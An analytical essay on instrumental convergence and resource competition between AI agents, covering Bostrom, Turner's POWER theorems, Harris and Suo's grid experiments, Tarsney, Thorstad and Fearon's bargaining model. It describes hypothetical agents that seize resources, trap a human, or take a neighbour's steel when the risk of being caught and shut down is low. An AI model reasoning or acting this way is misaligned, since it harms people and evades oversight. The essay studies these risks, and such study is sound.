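If spare steel costs nothing, the paperclip agent will take all 30 leftover units. Taking ten of the staple agent's 40 units would also raise its chance of success, by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but would leave the staple agent unable to fill its order. The size of that loss makes no difference to the paperclip agent, because its utility function doesn't include it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of some of Bostrom's arguments, calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources to infrastructure at people's expense.

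Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, says this problem is probably easy to avoid, and suggests that designers could round the agent's estimated chance of success or subtract a small amount of utility for every resource it uses. The last column of the table shows the effect of a small penalty. The first ten spare units add more expected utility than the penalty subtracts, but the next ten do not, so the agent stops at 40. Rounding to the nearest whole percent has the same result, because 99.9% then counts as 100%.

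A deadline can also reduce competition, because an agent that cares only about how many boxes leave the factory today has no use for more steel tomorrow.

These repairs assume that someone can edit the utility function, so they are of little use if the agent learned its goals in training and nobody knows exactly what they are. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an agent would probably have many preferences, and that a single insatiable one would make the whole set insatiable. People stop wanting more oxygen when they have enough to breathe, but they also want to improve the world, and they don't run out of improvements to make. An agent whose only goal was to paint one car red could still spend resources on checking the colour and on defences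 to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue.

The same page compares such an agent with people. Chimpanzees are endangered mainly because people want land and wood, not because people hate them. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't protect the chimpanzees, because people can use both that land and the forest. Even an agent that could be satisfied might need a whole solar system first, or might see people as a threat because they could build a rival to it.

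This argument shows that an agent would probably prefer to have more resources, but not how strongly. In the table, a charge of 0.002 was enough to stop the agent from taking a second batch of spares. A weak preference matters most when the agent loses almost nothing by taking resources, as might happen if it were much more powerful than everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* says that such an agent would give up a little by leaving people alone, so it would need some reason to do it.

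Several researchers have proposed making AI systems easier to satisfy. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building systems that people could satisfy with few resources, if robustly safe systems proved infeasible. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such preferences to hunger and suggests that an AI might concentrate on being helpful once people had satisfied them. It adds that the first line of defence should be to avoid giving AI systems unintended motivations.

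Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have a utility function that flattens out without ever becoming completely level. This would apply to resources such as money and computing power, whatever the system's terminal goal turned out to be. For resources worth w dollars, one of its examples is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This agent gets almost all its possible utility from the first few hundred dollars. At $394, its utility is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and will have nothing if it fails. The attempt then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, an offer of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.98, which is also about 0.5, so it would cooperate for roughly that amount. A paperclip agent whose utility rose in proportion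 to its resources would want more than half the universe in exchange.

This agent would still accept more money if it could get it without risk, and Forethought acknowledges that an agent almost certain of winning would rebel. If the function flattened out even faster, the agent would have little reason to compete for the universe, but it would have a strong reason to compete for small amounts of money. For example, an agent that gets nearly all its possible utility from its first few dollars might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

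The total demand also depends on whether the agent's goal is indexical, meaning that each copy of an AI system cares only about its own payment. If so, people would have to pay every copy separately, whereas one payment can satisfy all the copies if each cares equally about payments to any of them.

### From common interest to zero-sum

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort interactions by how far the agents' objectives agree. In a *common-interest* case, the agents have identical preferences over outcomes. In a *constant-sum* case, also called zero-sum, their objectives are completely opposed, and their utilities always add up to the same total on suitable scales. *Mixed-motive* cases lie in between, with objectives that overlap but aren't identical. The steel examples can be placed on the same scale:

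| Case | Example | What the agents want |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Two copies both want more paperclips to exist | The same outcome, whoever makes the paperclips |
| Mixed motives | Working together yields 150 boxes instead of 100 | To work together, but each with a bigger share |
| Zero-sum | Two agents divide 100 units, and each values every box equally | Opposite outcomes |

If two agents want the same prize and only one can win it, they don't have a common interest in this sense, and neither do the two copies that each want "steel for me". Members of a team that wins or loses together do have a common interest, at least in winning. Hammond and colleagues point out that even teammates may care about who scores the winning point, so people seldom have exactly the same objectives. It is easier to give two AI agents identical ones.

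Agents that share an objective can still fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both specialised models were trying to let the ambulance through, so their failures are not evidence of different goals. The models are several generations old, but more capable agents would still have to know which convention the others were following.

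Purely zero-sum situations are rare outside simple examples. The steel example is zero-sum only because it covers nothing but the division of the steel. Suppose the agents could also fight over the delivery, ruining 40 units and leaving each with 30. Both would prefer 50 each, so they share an interest in avoiding the fight, though they might fail to do so.

Attitudes to risk can also create a common interest, even if no steel is wasted. The cautious paperclip machine that gave 50 boxes a utility of 0.7 would rather have those 50 boxes than an even chance of 100 or none, which has an expected utility of 0.5. A staple machine that values every box equally gives 51 certain boxes a utility of 0.51, so it also prefers them to the same gamble. Both machines would therefore rather divide the steel, with enough for 49 boxes of paperclips and 51 of staples, than toss a coin for all of it, although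 they still rank the possible divisions in opposite orders.

Hammond and colleagues hold that agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. If AI agents are well aligned with the people who use them, their interactions should include both cooperation and competition, as human society does. Two self-driving cars may each benefit from getting ahead, but each would lose far more in a crash than it could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. A user might benefit from an AI assistant that reserved a table at every restaurant in town so that the user could choose later, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could find a table.

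Mixed motives can make an agent's task harder. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can choose an equilibrium strategy that guarantees it a minimum payoff whatever its opponent does. When two agents can share gains, there may be many reasonable ways to divide them, and the agents can choose incompatible ones.

The conclusion that one agent can gain only if the other loses is therefore too strong for most real cases. When the two agents can make 150 boxes together, both gain by starting the project. They compete only once they have found the most productive way to use the steel and have to divide the output.

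### Carlsmith's objection to the "battle of the utility functions"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises a tendency in discussions of AI risk, especially those influenced by Yudkowsky, to treat the future as a "battle of the utility functions", in which every agent has a favourite kind of stuff and the winner turns the galaxies into it. He thinks this combines two different worries. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will become so powerful that their values, rather than human values, determine the future.

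Carlsmith separates the two worries by imagining a group of people who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money on making paperclips. Most liberal societies would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors. He then supposes that the group is unusually productive. It makes everyone else richer and healthier, and gradually acquires most of the world's wealth through honest trade. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous share, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

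All four premises of the argument apply to this society. The group and its neighbours have different uses for the same resources, and more for one means less for the other, but nobody attacks anyone. Carlsmith describes this as closer to "raw competition for resources", and compares it to two countries racing to settle empty territory rather than one defending itself against an invasion. He still thinks that turning almost everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, even if the group respected everyone's rights.

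His objection therefore doesn't refute the argument for competition, but it limits what one can infer from the conclusion. The paperclip lovers are peaceful because they want something besides paperclips, or because there are things they won't do to get paperclips. A utility function that gives less value to boxes made from stolen steel could represent this. The agent would still want more steel but would have a reason not to steal it.

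Carlsmith also argues that a nice agent gives some weight to what other agents want, simply because they want it. If the paperclip agent changed its goal to nails, a nice neighbour would start to care about nails, while a neighbour that valued paperclips would lose interest in helping it. The steel example suggests that a small amount of niceness may not be enough. An agent that cared half as much about its neighbour's boxes as about its own still wanted all the steel when it could take it without losing anything, so a rule against theft would protect the neighbour better.

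Some preferences set agents against each other even when there are enough resources for everyone. Suppose the staple agent's utility is s − p, so that it loses one unit for every box of paperclips in the world. It will object to the paperclip agent's 30 boxes even if 30 units of steel are left over. Carlsmith calls preferences about what others do with what is properly theirs "meddling preferences". He notes that many theories of what makes the world good are meddling, because they apply to the whole world, including what belongs to other people. A strict utilitarian, for example, might regret that someone collects stamps when they would get more pleasure from another hobby. This opposition doesn't depend on scarcity, so the argument about resources doesn't cover it.

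Yudkowsky agrees that people can be nice, but he expects niceness to be peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. He doesn't expect AI systems to have it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith leaves open whether Yudkowsky is right. His essay is mainly about how people should treat agents with different values, and he argues that different values alone don't make a law-abiding agent an enemy.

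### Agents that are unsure what they want

Eckersley's main proposal is that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a definite utility function. He starts from proofs in ethics that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several principles that each seem hard to reject. Together, the principles imply that one population is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first.

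He suggests treating such a circle as a reason for uncertainty. The system could have gaps in its preferences, like those Thornley defends, or it could assign probabilities, such as being 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, because any complete ranking must disagree with at least one of the n comparisons in a circle. The probabilities of disagreeing with each comparison must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or higher, which is a third for a circle of three.

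Eckersley makes two conjectures, without proof, about how agents' certainty about their objectives affects how they treat other agents. His "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases if their objectives are certain, open-ended and always reward having more. His "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this, unless the other agents are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares the certain agents to totalitarian movements, which have often claimed to be certain about morality.

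The steel example gives a reason to doubt the second one as it stands. Suppose a machine is 60% sure that only boxes of paperclips matter and 40% sure that only boxes of staples do. If it counts a box of either on the same scale and averages over the two possibilities, a division with x boxes of paperclips has an expected value of

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x

This is highest when x is 100. Although the machine is far from certain, it prefers that all the steel become paperclips, just as a certain machine would. If it expected to learn later which product mattered, it might save the steel instead, which would still leave the staple agent with none.

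Eckersley considers other ways of making decisions. A system could act only when its best option leads the second best by some margin of probability, and otherwise ask a person. If the required margin were 30 percentage points, the machine with the 60–40 split would ask before taking any steel. A machine with gaps in its preferences might have no preference between the possible divisions, and so no reason to take the staple agent's share. The conjecture is more plausible for machines like these, but it then depends on both the agent's uncertainty and what the agent does when it is uncertain.

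Even these machines could have a reason to compete with a third agent that wanted to turn all the steel into nails, because that agent would threaten both of the goals they were considering. Eckersley's conjecture allows this exception.

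## Do agents with unrelated goals want the same resources?

A machine that makes nails would compete with the paperclip and staple machines because all three products need steel. The reason any of them would compete with a machine that proves theorems is less obvious. The argument for competition covers such cases only if agents with unrelated goals still want many of the same things, as the thesis of instrumental convergence claims. Supporters of the thesis first argued for it informally, and later researchers turned their arguments into theorems about idealised agents. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated pairs of agents to test whether unrelated goals would bring them into conflict.

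### The informal case

Omohundro made the case first, in two papers from 2008. In Bostrom's summary, Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have several "basic drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most people in modern societies have good reason to file one whatever else they want, because failing to do so leads to trouble that would get in the way of their other plans.

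Bostrom calls a goal convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

His reasoning about resources starts from the fact that matter and energy can serve almost any purpose once an agent has the technology to convert them. With enough metal and electricity, the theorem prover could run more computers, keep backup copies of itself and build defences, even though it has no use for steel as such. The paperclip machine wants the same metal and electricity for its factory.

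Bostrom also expects that an advanced agent will need very little effort to acquire extra resources. Once it can build a spaceship that repairs and copies itself, it only has to launch one, and the copies can settle much of the universe. Even a small benefit, such as slightly better defences for the one planet the agent cares about, would then be enough reason to acquire more resources.

The argument depends heavily on resources being easy to acquire. An agent that maximises expected utility acquires a resource only if it expects to gain more than it gives up, and Bostrom grants that sometimes it won't gain enough. An agent without easy ways to gather or convert resources may do better to use what it already has. Even intelligence isn't always worth maintaining. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its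 own brain.

Bostrom makes another exception for agents that face rivals of similar strength. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and he says that strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands yet. His argument is harder to apply to competition because his clearest examples involve a single superintelligence without serious opposition. He gives each agent a reason to want resources, but leaves it much less certain how hard each will pursue them when another might resist.

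### Counting goals

Bostrom speaks of "a wide range of final goals" without saying how to measure the range. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a way to measure it for agents in a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models the world as a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. In this idealised setting the reward function is the agent's goal, but the rewards used to train a real system need not be that system's goal.

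Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Harris and Suo explain it with a person who knows that she will have a goal one day but doesn't yet know what it will be. She would do well to acquire money, friends and knowledge, which will probably help whether she decides to become a janitor or the president. The formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

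where s is the state, R(s) is the reward there, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect in total if it starts from s. The average is over the possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward today. Subtracting R(s) means that the agent gets no credit for starting somewhere pleasant, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

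Suppose a machine with steel can make a permanent choice to turn it into paperclips, staples or nails, while a machine without steel can only stand idle. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the average reward of the best final state within reach. With n reachable states, that average is n/(n + 1), so the machine without steel has a POWER of 1/2 and the machine with steel has a POWER of 3/4. A fourth product would raise the 3/4 only to 4/5, because each extra option adds less than the one before.

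Turner and colleagues also proved theorems about what optimal agents do. Suppose the machine must either take a delivery of steel or stand idle forever. It can end up idle or with one of the three products, so there are four possible final states. We can assign any four different rewards to these states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, one of the three products has the highest reward, so a patient enough machine takes the steel. In the other six, standing idle has the highest reward, so the machine leaves the steel.

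The theorems extend this kind of counting to larger environments with suitable symmetries. Roughly, if one choice keeps more final states within reach than another, it is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions, namely that the agents maximise a discounted sum of separate rewards and that the situations they face have a particular structure. The counting also treats standing idle as just as likely to rank first as each of the other three possibilities. But engineers who train a machine to leave other people's deliveries alone are not choosing its goal at random, and they may well produce one of the six goals that leave the steel.

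The result also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Suppose the machine cares about its exact sequence of movements, and has two possible movements at every step whether or not it has any steel. After ten steps, it could have followed any of 1,024 sequences, whether it took the steel or left it. If each sequence has its own random reward, taking the steel is no more likely to be optimal than leaving it. The case for convergence therefore works only for agents whose goals concern outcomes, such as boxes of paperclips, rather than the details of how they moved.

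### Two agents on a grid

Turner's definition of POWER covers one agent at a time, and Harris and Suo also began with single agents. On a grid of three cells by three, an agent has the most POWER in the centre, because every cell is at most two steps away, whereas opposite corners are four steps apart. In a maze, an agent that cares almost entirely about the next step finds all the junctions about equally useful, while a far-sighted agent prefers a few cells near the middle of the whole maze. Harris and Suo suggest that this might lead to competition, because far-sighted agents value fewer places and two of them are more likely to want the same one. They add that experiments with single agents can't show whether this happens.

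They then put two agents on the small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Both move at the same time, and they can pass through each other or share a cell. Each agent can be in any of nine cells, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A computer draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent in each joint state, and the agents learn in turn:

1. The human finds the best policy for its reward function while the AI moves at random.
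2. The human's policy is now frozen, and the AI finds the best policy for its own reward function against it.
3. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average each agent's results to get its POWER in every joint state.

The order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people do that they seem not to learn at all by comparison. The human's POWER therefore measures how well people would fare if they kept the habits they had formed before the AI arrived.

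Harris and Suo correlated the two agents' POWER across all 81 states. A positive correlation means the agents tend to do well in the same states, and a negative one means states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| How the two reward functions are related | Correlation between the agents' POWER |
|---|---|
| Always identical | 1 |
| Identical in a fifth of the draws, unrelated in the rest | About 0 |
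| Always unrelated | About −0.5 |

The correlation of 1 follows from the set-up, because agents with identical rewards always receive the same reward at the same time. With identical rewards, the human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.9206) than when their positions are swapped (0.9139). The human benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own, because the AI pursues the same goals and plans better.

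When the rewards are unrelated, the human does best in the centre with the AI stuck in a corner, and does worse the more options the AI has. The AI also prefers the centre, but the human's position hardly matters to it, apparently because it can exploit the human's fixed policy so effectively. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents tend to disagree about which states are useful even though neither has a goal of harming the other.

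The correlation of −0.5 is an average tendency, so some states may still suit both agents. The conflict is much weaker than in the steel example, where the two machines ranked every division in opposite orders.

### Why the agents disagree

Two agents can occupy the same cell on this grid, and neither uses anything up, so the negative correlation must come from something other than scarcity.

It comes from the rewards, which depend on where both agents are. As Harris and Suo explain in a footnote, when the AI moves to another cell, the rewards for the cells the human can move to change completely. Each agent therefore has strong, arbitrary preferences about the other's position. An AI in the centre can quickly move the pair towards the joint states it prefers, which are no better for the human than random ones.

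If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own cell, neither agent's position would affect how well the other did, since the agents can't obstruct each other. The correlation across the 81 states would then be exactly zero. Unrelated goals produce disagreement in this experiment only because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, and neither agent fully controls both.

This makes the experiment a poor model of two machines that want steel and are otherwise indifferent to each other, but a better model of agents with preferences about the world as a whole. For example, two planners with different ideas of how a city should look would disagree about which city to end up with even if every building plot could hold both their designs. Carlsmith's "meddling preferences" work in much the same way.

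The frozen human policy is another limitation. Real people would notice the AI and change their behaviour, and they might try to restrict it or make a deal with it. The AI also knows exactly how the human will act, so the experiment leaves out competition caused by mistrust, which can arise even between agents with identical goals. For example, two agents who want the same house built, but can't tell whether the other is competent, might each hoard bricks to make sure the job gets done properly.

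It is also easy to read too much into the reward correlation of 0.2 at which the disagreement disappears. Harris and Suo varied the correlation by mixing two extreme cases, so that a correlation of 0.2 means identical rewards in a fifth of the draws and unrelated rewards in the rest. Each state's POWER is then a weighted average:

POWER at 0.2 = 0.2 × (POWER with identical rewards) + 0.8 × (POWER with unrelated rewards)

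Other ways of producing partly similar goals could give a different threshold, because an AI that has exactly the human's goals one time in five differs from one that always shares a fifth of them.

Correlation is a crude measure of how well goals agree. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, which the AI scores from 1 to 100. The human gives the first 99 the same scores but gives the last one 0. The correlation is about 0.94, but an AI that can choose freely will pick the last outcome, which is the human's worst. Harris and Suo similarly warn that a correlation coefficient is not a useful measure of alignment for any real application.

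### Agents that can block each other

For their last experiments, Harris and Suo used a maze of 31 cells, with 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They tested only agents with unrelated rewards and again found a negative correlation between the two agents' POWER. They then added a rule that two agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. The rule makes each cell scarce in the same way as the steel in the steel argument, because an agent standing in a corridor keeps the other out of it.

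The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Short-sighted agents became less opposed because both preferred to keep their distance. Each had less POWER when the other was right next to it, since a neighbour blocks some of its moves.

Far-sighted agents became more opposed to each other. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and the AI had the most POWER when the human was inside it and the AI was two steps away from being able to seal it off. The human had much less POWER in those states. The AI's advantage came from having the option to trap the human, since actually standing guard at the mouth of the corridor would have limited its own movements. The researchers were surprised that the effect appeared rather abruptly as they made the agents more patient.

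Before the rule came in, the far-sighted agents were the less opposed of the two pairs. Looking further ahead therefore worsened the conflict of interest only once one agent had a way to restrict the other and the AI was patient enough to benefit from it.

Harris and Suo describe their results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, but they call their conclusions anecdotal rather than systematic. They published a handful of examples from hundreds of experiments. In early tests, the way the AI moved while the human was learning seemed to affect the results fairly strongly. The experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can come to value opposite things, but not how often this would happen outside a maze. Experiments with language-model agents bear more directly on how current systems behave.

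### Defining power

Readers of the first post doubted that POWER captures the ordinary idea of power. One reader imagined Fred buying a used car, where both he and the seller would accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. Fred publicly commits, in a way the seller can verify, never to pay more than $5,000. He now has fewer options, but the seller's best move is to sell him the car for $5,000. The same reader noted that if power means having open options, babies have more of it than adults, because every decision in life rules out some options.

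Harris replied that the value of giving up options depends on the situation, and said Fred's commitment was like guarding the mouth of the corridor. He accepted the point about babies.

The reader's other example was a superhuman paperclip maximiser, which might be so specialised that it would be useless at anything else. It would score badly on POWER even though most people would call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would go through two phases. In the first it accumulates POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into a giant computer, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils. In the second it uses that POWER to make paperclips and gradually loses its other options. Maximisers of these four products would act in much the same way for a while and then diverge, just as the paperclip and staple machines agreed about mining the ore but disagreed once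 the steel arrived.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that a definition of power can make the convergence thesis true but trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, then power is useful to every agent by definition, but this doesn't show whether any particular agent will want a resource such as steel. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are genuinely convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them.

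Tarsney replies by defining power without mentioning the agent's own ends. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, the gambles over outcomes that also appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He then considers an agent with a random utility function. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

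If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the additional lotteries would let the agent do a little better whatever its goals were, it is almost certain to choose that position, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

These proofs are short, but they don't just follow from what "power" means, and they bear on some of Bostrom's more specific goals. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, whereas a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and has other options too. Free information never reduces an agent's range, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more cautious about resources such as money, energy and computing power, which count as power in this sense only to the extent that they help with any end whatever. He says this takes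 quite a bit of idealisation. Gallow's objection to the steel argument therefore still has some force. The mathematics can show that a wider range of options is useful, but someone has to check whether more steel would widen a particular agent's range.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), a self-described work in progress, goes further. It argues that people have used the term too unclearly to make meaningful predictions about the real world, and that the definition may be impossible to repair. On the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks, the thesis predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. The essay also groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, which have very rarely been right. It criticises how people in AI safety have relied on the idea, including in discussions of this year's attack on the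 AI company Hugging Face.

"Incoherent" is too strong a word for a claim that Tarsney states so precisely. He defines which agents it covers, which choices it compares and what would count as a counterexample. Arepo's complaint about prediction is harder to answer, because the precise claim applies when one option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face such a choice, since most choices close off some possibilities and open others. People who explain an actual incident by instrumental convergence usually mean something looser than anything he proved. They would need to show that the agent took a resource as a means to some further goal, and that agents with quite different goals would have done the same.

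### From useful to pursued

Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out an account of convergence in which a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. The second part doesn't follow from the first. Most people could do more of what they want with twice as much money, but few of them take a second job, and even fewer rob a bank.

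An agent can have a use for a resource and still do better not to take it. Suppose the paperclip machine has a 90% chance of filling an order, and more steel would raise that to 95%. If it tries to take its neighbour's steel, there is a 10% chance that someone will catch it and shut it down. Its chance of filling the order would then be 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which is worse than the 90% it has if it leaves the steel alone. If the risk of being caught were only 1%, the chance would be 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, and taking the steel would be worth trying, even though the machine's goal and the usefulness of steel haven't changed.

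Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI agents will disempower humanity. He holds that it requires a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough.

Thorstad criticizes a stronger claim than the claim that agents will compete. An agent has to want power enough to take enormous risks before it will try to overthrow a government, but it may compete with other agents just by wanting steel enough to bid for it at an auction. Two bidders can drive up the price for each other without breaking any rules. The weaker forms of convergence that survive Thorstad's criticism could be enough to make agents compete, although they may not support predictions of catastrophe.

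Tarsney replies for the more worried side that the thesis doesn't have to be certain to matter, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough cause for concern. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would have serious consequences. His own theorems don't show this.

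Turner himself has since criticized part of this research. In a May 2023 note at the top of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argues that a reward function is not a goal, because it is usually used to adjust a network during training. He adds that real systems don't follow optimal policies, so a trained machine may overlook useful steel even if it does want paperclips.

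His criticism doesn't affect Bostrom's informal argument, which concerns what an agent wants rather than what it was rewarded for in training. But it removes much of the support that the theorems seemed to give. To predict that a trained system will seek resources, we need evidence that it has goals extending into the future and plans well enough to see how resources would be useful. Developers could also train the system to dislike taking power. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the possibility doesn't change what we should expect on average. But developers usually know something about the agents they train, and can try to make the aversion more likely.

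### When the goal decides which option gives more power

Tarsney's main negative result is that no complete ranking of options by power would predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Under any measure of power, an agent's choice between some pairs of options will depend on the sort of goal it has.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other option lets it favour any one of them, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the rest have 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0. An agent that is hard to please gives only one outcome a utility of 1. Their expected utilities are as follows:

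| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to rule out the one disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants to improve the odds of the one prize. An observer therefore couldn't predict both choices by asking which option gives more power. To predict which option a typical agent would prefer, the observer would have to know whether typical agents are easy or hard to please.

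An option that offers more choices isn't always more likely to be picked, either. Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons, both of which give a 1/6 chance of nails. The first button gives a 1/2 chance of paperclips and a 1/3 chance of staples. The second lets the machine choose between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of paperclips and a 1/2 chance of staples, and a lottery with a 1/6 chance of paperclips and a 2/3 chance of staples. A machine that prefers paperclips to staples will press the first button, and one that prefers staples will press the second. If we know nothing about the machine's goals, it is equally likely to press either button.

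This limits what the convergence thesis can predict about resources. If the paperclip machine can get more steel without giving anything up, the thesis gives a reason to expect that it will take some. If it has to choose between steel and a faster computer or its neighbour's goodwill, the thesis may not help predict its choice unless we also consider its goal.

The prediction becomes more reliable as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that power could guarantee its best outcome, whatever its utility function. The easy-to-please agent could rule out its disaster, and the hard-to-please agent could secure its prize. No agent will ever have quite this much power, but one that could get close would find that nearly as attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would set back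 its goals a great deal.

In a world like the present one, with many agents and no prospect of absolute power for any of them, seeking power tends to be risky and rules out other things that an agent may want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that the instrumental convergence thesis might be of relatively little use for predicting how agents would behave in such a world. Bostrom reached a similar view about rivals of equal strength with a different argument. The thesis is therefore less informative about many roughly equal agents than about one that has almost no competitors left.

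One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would agree to any other toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

The pizza example works because everyone is willing to give way. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power is then at least partly rivalrous, and he leaves it to others to work out exactly when disempowering other agents becomes a convergent goal. For example, a machine that wants to be sure of next month's steel may have a reason to weaken its neighbour even though it has enough for this month's order.

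## Whether competing agents fight, bargain or merge

Two machines that rank every division of the steel in opposite orders still both want to avoid ruining any of it in a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing on terms. His answer is now the standard starting point for predicting whether competing AI agents would fight.

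### The range of possible bargains

Suppose the paperclip machine and the staple machine compete for 100 units of steel. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner, and each machine has an even chance of winning. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 units from a fight. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40 units, so the paperclip machine's share can be anything between 40 and 60.

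The range is 20 units wide, whichever machine is stronger, because a fight would destroy 20 units. If the paperclip machine had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 56 units from a fight and the staple machine would expect 24. The paperclip machine's share would then have to be between 56 and 76 units. It would get more steel by being stronger, but neither machine would gain by fighting.

These figures assume that each machine values every unit equally. A cautious machine would settle for less. If its utility is the square root of the steel it holds, an even chance of 80 units or nothing is worth 0.5 × √80, which equals √20, so it would accept any offer above 20 units. This caution makes a fight easier to avoid, but it lets the other machine demand a larger share.

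Fearon argues that under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to war. He finds essentially two reasons they might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

### When each side expects to win

If both machines believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from a fight, and no split of 100 units can give both that much. Slight overconfidence doesn't rule out a deal. If each puts its chance at 60%, each expects 48 units from a fight, so both would still accept an even split. With these costs, agreement becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

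Sharing information may not solve the problem. Suppose the staple machine has found a way to jam its neighbour's motors. If it only says so, the neighbour has little reason to believe it, because a machine without such a trick could make the same claim to get more steel. If it demonstrates the trick, the neighbour can protect its motors. The two could agree that the staple machine will get ten extra units if an inspector confirms its claim, but asking for the inspection would still warn the neighbour that it has a weakness to look for.

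### When one side is growing stronger

Machines that agree about their chances of winning can still fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose the steel comes in ten monthly deliveries of 100 units. A fight would destroy 20 units of that month's delivery, and the winner would get the other 80 and all later deliveries. The odds are even this month, but new equipment will give the paperclip machine a 90% chance of winning from next month on.

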